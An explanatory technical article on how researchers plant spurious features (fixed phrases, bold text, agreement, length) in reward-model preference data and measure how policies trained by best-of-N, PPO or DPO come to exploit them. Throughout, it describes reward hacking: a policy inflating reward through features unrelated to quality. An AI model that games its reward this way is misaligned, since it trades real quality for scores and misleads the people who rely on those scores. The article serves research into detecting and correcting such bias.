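# Spurious features planted in reward-model training data and how policies exploit them

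## What is an experiment with a planted feature, and why run one?

Developers train language models partly on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the winner more likely. Winning answers may also happen to be longer, use more bold text or agree with the user more often, and training can reinforce these accidental patterns instead of quality. In an experiment with a planted feature, researchers create such a pattern on purpose. They add something irrelevant to a known share of the winning answers, train on the altered data in the usual way, and measure the result.

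In *RRM*, for example, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of about one in ten winning answers. They then tested whether a model trained on these data to judge answers would favor those that open with the phrase. The phrase doesn't affect an answer's quality, so any extra credit the model gives for it is an error whose size can be measured.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

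Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model.

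The data for the middle step consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

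$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both responses get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. No term in the loss measures quality, so the model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, including a fixed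 phrase that appears mostly in chosen responses.

Some reward models don't score each response separately. Liu and colleagues used a pairwise ranking model, which takes both responses at once and outputs "A" or "B", so researchers can detect a preference for the phrase only from the model's comparisons.

### From scores to behaviour

Best-of-N, the simplest way to use a reward model, samples N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't train the policy, but it can change the output a great deal. Suppose 5% of the policy's responses open with some phrase, and the reward model always ranks these above the rest. The best of 8 samples then has the phrase with probability $1-0.95^8$, about 34%, and the best of 64 has it about 96% of the time. If the policy never produces the phrase, best-of-N can't select it.

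Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy towards the ones that scored well. Left alone it would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

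$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

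This objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shows how a small scoring error affects the policy. Suppose two responses differ only in an opening phrase, and the reward model scores the one with the phrase higher by $\delta$. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 7, and halving $\beta$ raises it to about 55. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so these factors describe what training pushes toward, not what a given run will produce.

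Rafailov and colleagues turned the same solution around to avoid reinforcement learning. To find a response's reward from it, divide the policy's probability of the response by the starting model's, take the logarithm and multiply by $\beta$. The result is the reward up to a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels within a pair. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs with the loss

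$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

In words, training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

One can run DPO directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Experiments with planted features more often run it on samples labelled by a reward model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt (Liu and colleagues used five), the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. When DPO runs directly on human preferences, the policy is its own implicit reward model, so one can't examine the two separately.

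### Spurious features, and where a bias can sit

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses an interventional definition, under which a feature is spurious if changing it, while holding fixed everything that bears on quality, doesn't change human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical definition, which applies to a fixed set of test responses called the audit distribution. A feature is spurious on that distribution if, once the prompt and the response's other features are known, also knowing this feature doesn't change the expected true reward.

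Length can be classified differently under the two definitions. Padding an answer doesn't improve it, so length looks spurious under the first. But if the longer answers in the audit set also tend to be better, length may count as relevant under the second, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. A meaningless phrase that a researcher inserts at random into test responses is classified the same way under both.

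The labels, the reward model and the policy can each have a length bias, and each needs its own test. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran all three kinds of test in *From Lists to Emojis*.

To look for bias in the labels, the researchers compared chosen responses with rejected ones. In about 50,000 comparisons by human users of LMSYS Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the chosen responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. This is only a correlation. To test the reward models, the researchers took responses containing a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and checked which version scored higher, using 200 pairs for each pattern. An unbiased model would prefer the bold version about half the time. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, preferred it 98% of the time. It preferred responses with a link only 27% of the time, so a reward model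 can also be biased against a feature. For the policies, the researchers counted how many responses contained the pattern.

The three results need not agree. Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that preference training can put weight on a spurious feature even when the raters ignore it. Zhang and colleagues may have seen a similar effect in practice. They deleted every training example with bold text and trained a reward model on the rest, yet it still scored the bold version of a response higher in 57.5% of 200 pairs. That is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it is weak evidence on its own.

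A policy may also have a habit that did not come from the reward model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the starting models in the same study, already used bold and lists heavily before any further training, and for some experiments Zhang and colleagues switched to a version that used them less. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, had the same problem with a phrase they had planted. They had first fine-tuned their model to imitate the chosen responses, and this alone made it start responses with the phrase by default.

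### Why ordinary preference data cannot settle the matter

In the dataset of 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the chosen response is the longer one about 60% of the time. Raters may mistake length for effort, or longer answers may contain more of what people asked for, in which case length is a real sign of quality. A reward model trained on these pairs might reward length itself or the content that tends to come with it, and it could fit the data about equally well either way.

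Liu and colleagues show with a short argument why the labels may not be able to decide. Let $S$ be how much better the first response serves the prompt and $A$ how much more of some artefact, such as length, it has. Suppose the probability that it wins is $\sigma(b_S S + b_A A)$. The question is whether $b_A$ is zero. If $A$ always moves in step with $S$, so that $A=kS$, then for any number $c$

$$b_S S + b_A A = (b_S - ck)\,S + (b_A + c)\,A$$

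Every choice of $c$ predicts exactly the same labels. Raters who care only about quality and raters who care about length would produce the same dataset, so collecting more of the same data won't show which kind of rater produced it.

Length and quality are never perfectly correlated in practice, and the proposition says only that the two cases are *not always* distinguishable. But telling them apart requires a measure of $S$ that doesn't come from the labels, and developers who had one would have little need of a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that many reward functions explain the same preferences, whatever the sample size, and that among these functions a spurious feature can look identical to a relevant one.

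Testing the reward model on fresh pairs doesn't expose the problem either, because fresh pairs from the same source contain the same pattern. Liu and colleagues note that if 80% of winning responses were longer, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting words. An earlier study of simulated control tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), found reward models that were accurate on held-out comparisons but led to poor policies. In one of its tasks, though, the reward model trained on the most data was largely sound, and the reinforcement learning had failed. A bad policy therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is bad, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

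### What planting adds

A researcher who plants a phrase in the training data knows in advance that it does not improve the answer, so the correct reward for it is zero. The researcher also knows how often the phrase appears and whether it is in the preferred or the rejected answer. The experiments use four kinds of feature, and the correct reward is more certain to be zero for some than for others.

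| Kind | Example | Removing it and leaving the rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "Sure, here is the response:" | Delete the words |
| Formatting | Bold text, lists | Strip the markup |
| Agreement | "Yes, you are right." | Delete the words, though the meaning changes if the user was in fact right |
| Length | Longer responses win a set share of pairs | No exact way: a shorter response has different content |

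Once the feature is planted, there are three things to measure. The first is reliance, which is how much the reward changes when only the feature is added or removed, $r(x,\,y\text{ with feature})-r(x,\,y\text{ without})$, usually averaged over a set of test responses. If this difference is zero for every response, the reward model has the property that Wang and colleagues call counterfactual invariance. Zhang and colleagues computed a coarser measure, the win rate between twins, which is how often the response with the feature gets a higher reward than the same response without it. A model that always rewards bold text slightly more scores 100%, the same as one that always rewards it much more. Lamparth and colleagues instead fit the reward as a weighted sum of features and take the feature's weight as the reliance. This works for length, where no twins exist, but the weight depends on the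 responses in the audit set.

Exploitation is how much more often the feature appears in the policy's output as a result of optimising against the reward model. Experimenters measure it by comparing the policy's output before and after optimisation. A careful experiment also includes a second policy optimised against a reward model trained without the planted pairs, because some of the rise may have other causes. In the DPO runs of Zhang and colleagues, for example, bold and lists became more common even under the reward model whose training data contained neither. Finally, experimenters measure the effect of a correction, which is how far reliance and exploitation fall when they change the data or the training method to remove the bias.

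Describing the planted data takes three more terms, which four pairs are enough to illustrate:

| Pair | Phrase in chosen response | Phrase in rejected response | Discordant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no |

A discordant pair is one in which exactly one response has the feature. Prevalence is the share of all pairs that are discordant, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Reliability is the share of discordant pairs in which the chosen response has the feature, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. A Bradley–Terry reward model whose only input was the phrase would learn nothing from pair 4, because its two responses always get equal scores. From the other three pairs, it would learn a bonus $w$ for the phrase such that $\sigma(w)=2/3$, so $w=\log 2\approx 0.69$. At a reliability of 100%, no finite bonus minimises the loss, so the bonus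 keeps growing until training stops.

The main experiments differ widely in prevalence and reliability. Liu and colleagues planted their phrase with about 10% prevalence and 100% reliability. Zhang and colleagues planted bold text and lists with the same reliability but a prevalence of only 0.14% to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in one response of every pair, the chosen one 80% of the time and the rejected one 20%, so its prevalence was 100% and its reliability 80%.

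## Why does a reward model learn a feature unrelated to quality?

A reward model can lower its loss by rewarding a meaningless phrase that appears mostly in chosen responses. With a single feature, one can calculate exactly how much reward the model adds for the phrase.

### One feature on its own

Suppose a reward model's only input is whether a response contains the phrase, which is unrelated to quality. The model gives a response $w$ points if the phrase is present and 0 if it isn't.

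Pairs that aren't discordant have a loss of $\ln 2$ for every value of $w$, so they have no effect on the weight. In a discordant pair the loss is $-\ln\sigma(w)$ if the chosen response has the phrase and $-\ln\sigma(-w)$ if the rejected one has it. With prevalence $q$ and reliability $p$, the average loss is

$$L(w)=(1-q)\ln 2+q\,\big[-p\ln\sigma(w)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-w)\big]$$

and its slope is

$$L'(w)=q\,\big(\sigma(w)-p\big)$$

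The slope is zero where $\sigma(w)=p$, so the loss is least at

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Prevalence multiplies the slope without changing where it reaches zero, so it affects how fast the model learns the bonus but not how large the bonus ends up. Reliability determines the final size.

In the 80/20 design that Wang and colleagues used, $p=0.8$ and the best weight is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. With this weight, if two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model assigns an 80% probability to the one with the phrase winning, which matches how often it wins in the data. The best weight would still be 1.39 if only half of the pairs had the phrase in exactly one answer.

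Liu and colleagues added their phrase only to chosen responses, in about 10% of pairs. That makes $p=1$ and the slope $q(\sigma(w)-1)$, which is negative for every $w$. A larger bonus always lowers the loss, so no finite weight minimises it. Only limited training and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) stop the weight from growing indefinitely. If $w$ starts at zero and follows the slope continuously, then $w+e^w=1+qt$ after training time $t$, so growth slows and $w$ increases roughly with the logarithm of time.

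The table shows the best weights with and without a penalty of $0.005\,w^2$. The size of the penalty is an arbitrary choice for illustration.

| Prevalence | Reliability | Best $w$, no penalty | Best $w$, with penalty | Accuracy using the phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.31 | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 10% | 100% | no limit | 1.63 | 55% |
| 1% | 100% | no limit | 0.40 | 50.5% |

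A phrase that appears in 10% of pairs barely helps the reward model predict the labels overall, because it gives no information about the other 90%. But if the phrase predicts the label correctly every time it appears, the reward model can give it a larger bonus than a phrase that predicts four labels out of five. The loss has no term that discounts a feature for being rare. The penalty does this indirectly, and at a prevalence of 1% it keeps the bonus small. Zhang and colleagues planted bold text and lists at a prevalence in that range.

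Some rare features predict the chosen response perfectly by luck. An irrelevant feature that appears in only five discordant pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of being in the chosen response every time. Among 1,000 such features, about 31 would look perfectly reliable.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, argues from the slope of the loss that DPO raises the weight on a spurious feature throughout training. But in the one-feature case, the weight $w$ rises only until it reaches $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it grows without limit only if the feature's reliability $p$ is 100%.

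### Adding a quality signal

A real reward model takes the whole response as input, so it can use other evidence to predict which response was chosen. Whether that evidence shrinks the bonus it gives the feature depends on how the feature got into the chosen responses.

In a planted experiment, the researcher usually looks at the label and then inserts the phrase. Suppose the phrase goes into the chosen response 80% of the time, regardless of what the two responses contain. By Bayes' rule, the phrase adds $\ln 4$ to the log-odds that the response containing it was chosen, on top of the log-odds from quality. The best weight is therefore still 1.39, even for a reward model that judges quality perfectly, because the phrase is additional evidence about the recorded label despite being unrelated to quality.

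Quality affects how fast the model learns the phrase. The weight update from each pair is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response being preferred. That probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and 12% when the chosen response scores 2 points higher because of its quality. So if the model learns quality early, the updates that teach it the phrase shrink to about a quarter of their original size.

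Outside such experiments, a feature may go with the chosen label only because better responses tend to have it. Suppose that one response in every pair is better, that raters pick it 90% of the time, and that it is the one with the feature 80% of the time. The raters themselves ignore the feature. It still ends up in the chosen response in 74% of pairs ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$), and its best weight depends on how well the reward model can tell which response is better:

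| How often the reward model identifies the better response | Best weight on the feature |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.05 |
| 80% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0 |

These weights assume unlimited data, so more pairs of the same kind wouldn't lower them. They would fall only if the model judged quality more accurately. Until it judges quality perfectly, the feature helps predict which response is better, and a model that fits the data well will use it.

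A planted phrase is a harsher test than a natural correlation of the same strength, because a better reward model would rely less on the natural feature, while the planted phrase would still predict the labels just as well.

When the two responses in a pair are equally good, a reward model can't use quality to predict which one was preferred, and some datasets consist mostly of such pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts that change over time. In 85% of the preference pairs, the rejected response was also factually correct, so the two differed only in style. Ordinary DPO on these pairs lowered the model's accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%. The experiment shows how much such pairs can reduce accuracy, though it used a single random seed and didn't measure reliance on any particular stylistic feature.

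### When the feature and quality always go together

The calculation with natural features assumed that the feature sometimes appears in the worse response. If it never does, it can't be distinguished from quality using the labels. In the full version of the proof sketched above, Liu and colleagues start from a causal diagram. The prompt and the two responses together determine the difference in quality $S$, while the responses alone determine the difference in the artefact $A$. $S$ affects the label $C$. Hypothesis $H_1$ is that $A$ also affects $C$, and $H_0$ is that it doesn't.

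The proof needs only one example in which the two hypotheses fit equally well, and perfect correlation supplies it. If $A=kS+c$ in every pair, with $k>0$, then $A-kS-c$ is always zero, and adding it changes no probability. Leaving out the noise terms, which don't change the argument,

$$\sigma(b_S S+\alpha)=\sigma\big((b_S-k)S+A+(\alpha-c)\big)$$

where $b_S$ is the weight on quality and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left side describes raters who ignore the artefact ($H_0$), and the right side describes raters who give it a weight of 1 ($H_1$). A reward model that uses the artefact and one that doesn't can therefore have exactly the same loss, however large the dataset.

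If a reward model is linear in quality $S$ and the artefact $A$ and starts from zero, gradient descent splits the effect between them. The artefact's share of each reward difference is $k^2/(1+k^2)$, where $k$ is how much the artefact varies relative to quality in the model's internal representation. The share is half if the two vary equally and 90% if the artefact varies three times as much. A feature that is easy to detect can thus account for most of the reward difference, even though quality fits the labels just as well.

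The video game CoinRun has the same kind of ambiguity. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how the coin is always on the right in the game's training levels, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. Levels with the coin elsewhere would separate the two goals. The causal diagram suggests a similar way to separate quality from the artefact in preference data. Quality depends on the prompt and the artefact doesn't, so attaching the same two responses to an unrelated prompt changes $S$ but not $A$.

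Reward models learn planted phrases because the altered labels favour them. The proof doesn't explain this, because a planted phrase isn't perfectly correlated with quality, and enough data would show that it predicts the label even between equally good responses.

### When the correlation is high but imperfect

In principle, any pairs in which the better response lacks the feature make it possible to distinguish the feature from quality, but there may be few such pairs. If quality is measured exactly and its correlation with the feature is $\rho$, estimating the feature's weight to a given precision takes roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many pairs as it would with no correlation, or about 5 times as many at $\rho=0.9$ and 50 times as many at $\rho=0.99$.

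Large preference datasets can often meet that demand, but accuracy figures may not show whether they have. Suppose the better response has the feature in 99% of pairs, and raters again pick the better one 90% of the time. A reward model that scores quality perfectly predicts 90% of the labels, and one that uses only the feature predicts 89.2%. A developer comparing the two on held-out pairs would see a difference of less than one point.

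The reward model also has to estimate quality from the text, and its estimates will contain errors. As in the table of natural features, any such error leaves some weight on the correlated feature, whatever the sample size.

### Early experiments in simulated control tasks

Tien and colleagues studied this failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of robot movements. They trained small neural networks on these labels, then trained a policy on each learned reward. The spurious correlations arose from the way the researchers generated the movements and weren't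 planted.

With 52,326 preference pairs, the results were:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the fault was in the reward model, not the policy training. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the policy increased speed far beyond anything in those data. A small weight on a feature can do great harm when the policy can increase that feature almost without limit, whereas a fixed phrase adds its bonus only once if the reward model detects only whether the phrase is present.

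Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Three changes made the problem worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** In Reacher, performance fell almost in a straight line as the reward model received more inputs with no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the error involved a relevant input. The model rewarded moving the spoon in one direction relative to the mouth, even past the head, instead of closeness to the mouth.
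- **Noisy labels.** Policies became much worse while the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. In one test with just under 3% of labels wrong, more data appeared to make the policy worse. Noise and irrelevant inputs together did more damage than either alone.
- **Missing information.** When the reward model in Feeding could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time.

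The missing-information result fits the calculation above. The less a reward model can detect of a response's quality, the more weight it puts on features that correlate with quality.

Larger reward models didn't reliably help. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on movements like those in its training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where 0 means equivalent), but further from it on the movements that policy training produced (0.707 against 0.598). More data didn't solve the problem in these three tasks either. The networks were tiny compared with language models and took named measurements as input instead of text, so the figures don't carry over to reward models for language.

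### A theory for DPO

Moya and colleagues extend the one-feature calculation to many features and to DPO, where the policy is its own implicit reward model. They make three main assumptions.

1. The policy is log-linear: $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ their weights. The list splits into core features $\phi_c$, which determine quality, and spurious features $\phi_s$.
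2. The spurious features meet the interventional definition given earlier, so their true weights are zero.
3. The differences in implicit reward within pairs stay small, which allows a straight line to stand in for the curve $\sigma$.

Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Let $\mu$ be its average and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, which records how the differences vary together. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in weights from the starting model, the slope of the DPO loss is approximately

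$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta$$

At the start $\tilde\theta=0$, so training moves directly along $\mu$. If a spurious feature is more common in chosen responses, the very first step already raises its weight. Training settles where the slope is zero, at $\Sigma\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\mu$. Solving for the spurious weights gives

$$\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Big[\big(I+\Sigma_{sc}M^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\big)\mu_s-\Sigma_{sc}M^{-1}\mu_c\Big],\qquad M=\Sigma_{cc}-\Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Sigma_{sc}$$

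The subscripts pick out the core and spurious parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. With one feature of each kind, the formula reduces to

$$\beta\tilde\theta_s=\frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The left side is the implicit reward for the feature, the counterpart of $w$. The term with $\mu_s$ is what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, which occurs when the feature is more common in chosen responses. The term with $\mu_c$ is correlation leakage, which occurs when the feature varies with quality. They prove that if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, the spurious weights are nonzero unless the terms cancel.

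With no core feature, a binary phrase has $\mu_s=q(2p-1)$ and $\Sigma_{ss}=q$. The prevalence $q$ cancels again, leaving an implicit reward of $2(2p-1)$. For the 80/20 design this is 1.2, close to the exact 1.39. The straight-line approximation is inaccurate for large rewards, so at 100% reliability it gives 2 even though the exact reward has no upper limit.

Because the leakage term has a minus sign, a feature gets a negative weight if it goes with higher quality but is no more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The reward model can fit such data only by penalizing the feature to offset the higher quality.

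The exception for cancellation applies to the example of natural features, where $\mu_s=0.48$, $\mu_c=0.8$, $\Sigma_{cs}=0.6$ and both $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are 1, so the numerator is $0.48-0.6\times0.8=0$. Whenever raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the core features capture everything they respond to, the best spurious weight is zero, however strong the correlation. Moya and colleagues describe cancellation as a rare case, which is true among all possible values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but ideal raters and a complete description of quality would produce it every time. A spurious weight can therefore survive with unlimited data only if one of these conditions fails, for example because someone has tampered with the labels, the model can't fully detect a quality signal, or the raters don't fit the formula.

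Prevalence does matter under a different measure of reliance. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses the average squared contribution of the spurious features to reward differences across the training pairs. For one binary feature, this is proportional to $q w^2$. With the penalised weights in the first table, the phrase with 10% prevalence and 100% reliability scores about 0.27, and the 80/20 phrase about 1.7. By this measure the rare phrase looks about a sixth as serious, although it earns a response the larger bonus.

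A spurious weight does no harm as long as the feature keeps predicting quality as it did in training. If the core features behave as before but the average spurious difference changes from $\mu_s$ to $\mu_s'$, the quantity that DPO maximises changes by about $\frac{\beta}{2}\tilde\theta_s^\top(\mu_s'-\mu_s)$. More data from the original source doesn't remove this sensitivity, because it doesn't change $\tilde\theta_s$.

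Moya and colleagues tested this with a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to the training data, 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it.

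## How much planted data does it take?

About 100 planted pairs were enough to change a reward model's preferences in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They mixed the pairs into a dataset of 71,600, and the resulting model preferred responses with lists 71.5% of the time, compared with 51% without the planted pairs.

How informative such a figure is depends on how the researchers measured reliance on the planted feature. They can compare two versions of one response, reverse the correlation in the test data, or have a language model rewrite the responses, but each method can mislead.

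### Two versions of one response

A short program can remove a planted phrase or bold text without changing anything else, so any difference in reward comes from the feature alone. The result still depends on which responses the researcher starts from. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that removing a feature from responses that have it can have a substantially different effect on reward from adding it to responses that don't. A test that deletes bold from long, structured answers may not predict how the reward model scores a one-line answer with bold added. The effect of adding matters more for exploitation, since a policy gains reward by putting the feature in responses that would otherwise lack it.

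Deletion can also damage the text. If a program strips the numbers and line breaks from a list of five countries, the result may be hard to read. A reward model that scores the original higher may be rewarding readability, which is arguably part of quality.

### Reversed test pairs

Another method is to train on data in which the chosen responses have the feature, then test on pairs in which the rejected responses have it. A reward model that relies on the feature will make more mistakes on the reversed pairs.

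How many more depends on the size of the bonus and on the gap between the scores without it. Let $m$ be how much higher the reward model scores the better response when neither response has the feature, and let $w$ be the bonus for the feature. On a reversed pair, where only the worse response has the feature, the model picks the better response only if $m>w$.

Suppose $m$ follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, and the bonus $w$ is 1.39, the best weight for the 80/20 design. The model is right on 75% of pairs without the feature, 94% of pairs where the better response has it, and 40% of pairs where the worse response has it. If every $m$ doubles and the bonus stays the same, accuracy without the feature is still 75%, but accuracy when the worse response has it rises to 58%. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the size of the bonus relative to the other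 differences in score, so two reward models with the same bonus can show quite different drops.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *InfAlign*, a paper mainly about training a policy whose responses will later go through a procedure such as best-of-N. They built their reward models on PaLM-2 S, a Google language model from 2023, using about 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness data and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of those in the harmlessness data. They then measured the reward models' accuracy on pairs with the phrase in the rejected response.

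The test compared ordinary rewards with calibrated ones. A calibrated reward replaces the raw score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that the response beats, counting ties as half. In their main experiments, Balashankar and colleagues estimated this share from 100 samples per prompt, so a response that beats 90 of them gets 0.9. On the reversed pairs, the calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, though the paper shows this only in a chart. It doesn't state what share of the training pairs had the phrase, so we can't tell from this test how much planted data it takes.

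It is also unclear why calibration would help. Balashankar and colleagues prove that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If the worse response gets a higher raw reward because it opens with "Sure", calibration can't move it below the better one. Calibrating a finished reward model could turn some of these mistakes into ties, because two responses can beat the same number of samples, but it couldn't correct them. Any further improvement would have to come from something else, such as training a separate reward model on calibrated scores. The paper's account of the test doesn't explain the gain, so the gain is weak evidence that calibration reduces reliance.

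Declining a harmful request is often the right answer, so a reward model could favor "Sorry, I can't help you with that" without any planted pairs, and part of that preference would be justified. "Sure" is closer to a meaningless phrase. Comparing each model with one trained on the unaltered data, and testing both on the same reversed pairs, would isolate the effect of planting.

### Rewriting responses with a language model

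No program can make a response shorter or more cheerful without changing anything else. The simplest alternative is to compare the average reward of responses that have the feature with the average of those that don't, which Reber and colleagues call the naive estimate. This estimate mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever accompanies it in the test data. If the negative reviews in a test set also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will appear to penalise negativity.

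Asking a language model to change only the feature gets closer to a true pair, but the model makes other changes too. GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, almost always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. Comparing the original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrected typos.

The RATE method rewrites the response a second time to restore the feature, then compares the two rewrites with each other. For a response $y$ that has the feature, write $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for the rewrite without it and $\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)$ for the version with the feature restored. The two estimates are

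$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad r(x,y)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response without the feature, the rewriter first adds it and then removes it. Averaging over many responses gives the estimated reliance.

To see why the second rewrite helps, suppose the reward is a sum of two parts. One part, $a$, depends on the feature and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The other, $b$, depends on details that the rewriter may alter, such as spelling. Let $\bar b$ be the average of $b$ after a rewrite. With one rewrite, the average difference is

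$$a(1)-a(0)+\big(b_{\text{original}}-\bar b\big)$$

and the term in brackets is an error. With two rewrites, both texts have been through the rewriter, so $\bar b$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving $a(1)-a(0)$.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same, on average, whether it adds or removes the feature. Those side effects must also have an additive effect on the reward, so that a typo lowers it by the same amount in a cheerful review as in a gloomy one. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under these assumptions, but stress that the proof shows only that such a method can work in some cases.

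They tested the method by planting a correlation in film reviews from the IMDB website. The feature was whether the review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on the reward. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, and scored them with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model from 2024. In one example with typos in 30% of the words, the scores were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
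|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points, but with two rewrites the estimated effect is zero. Over the whole set, the naive and one-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

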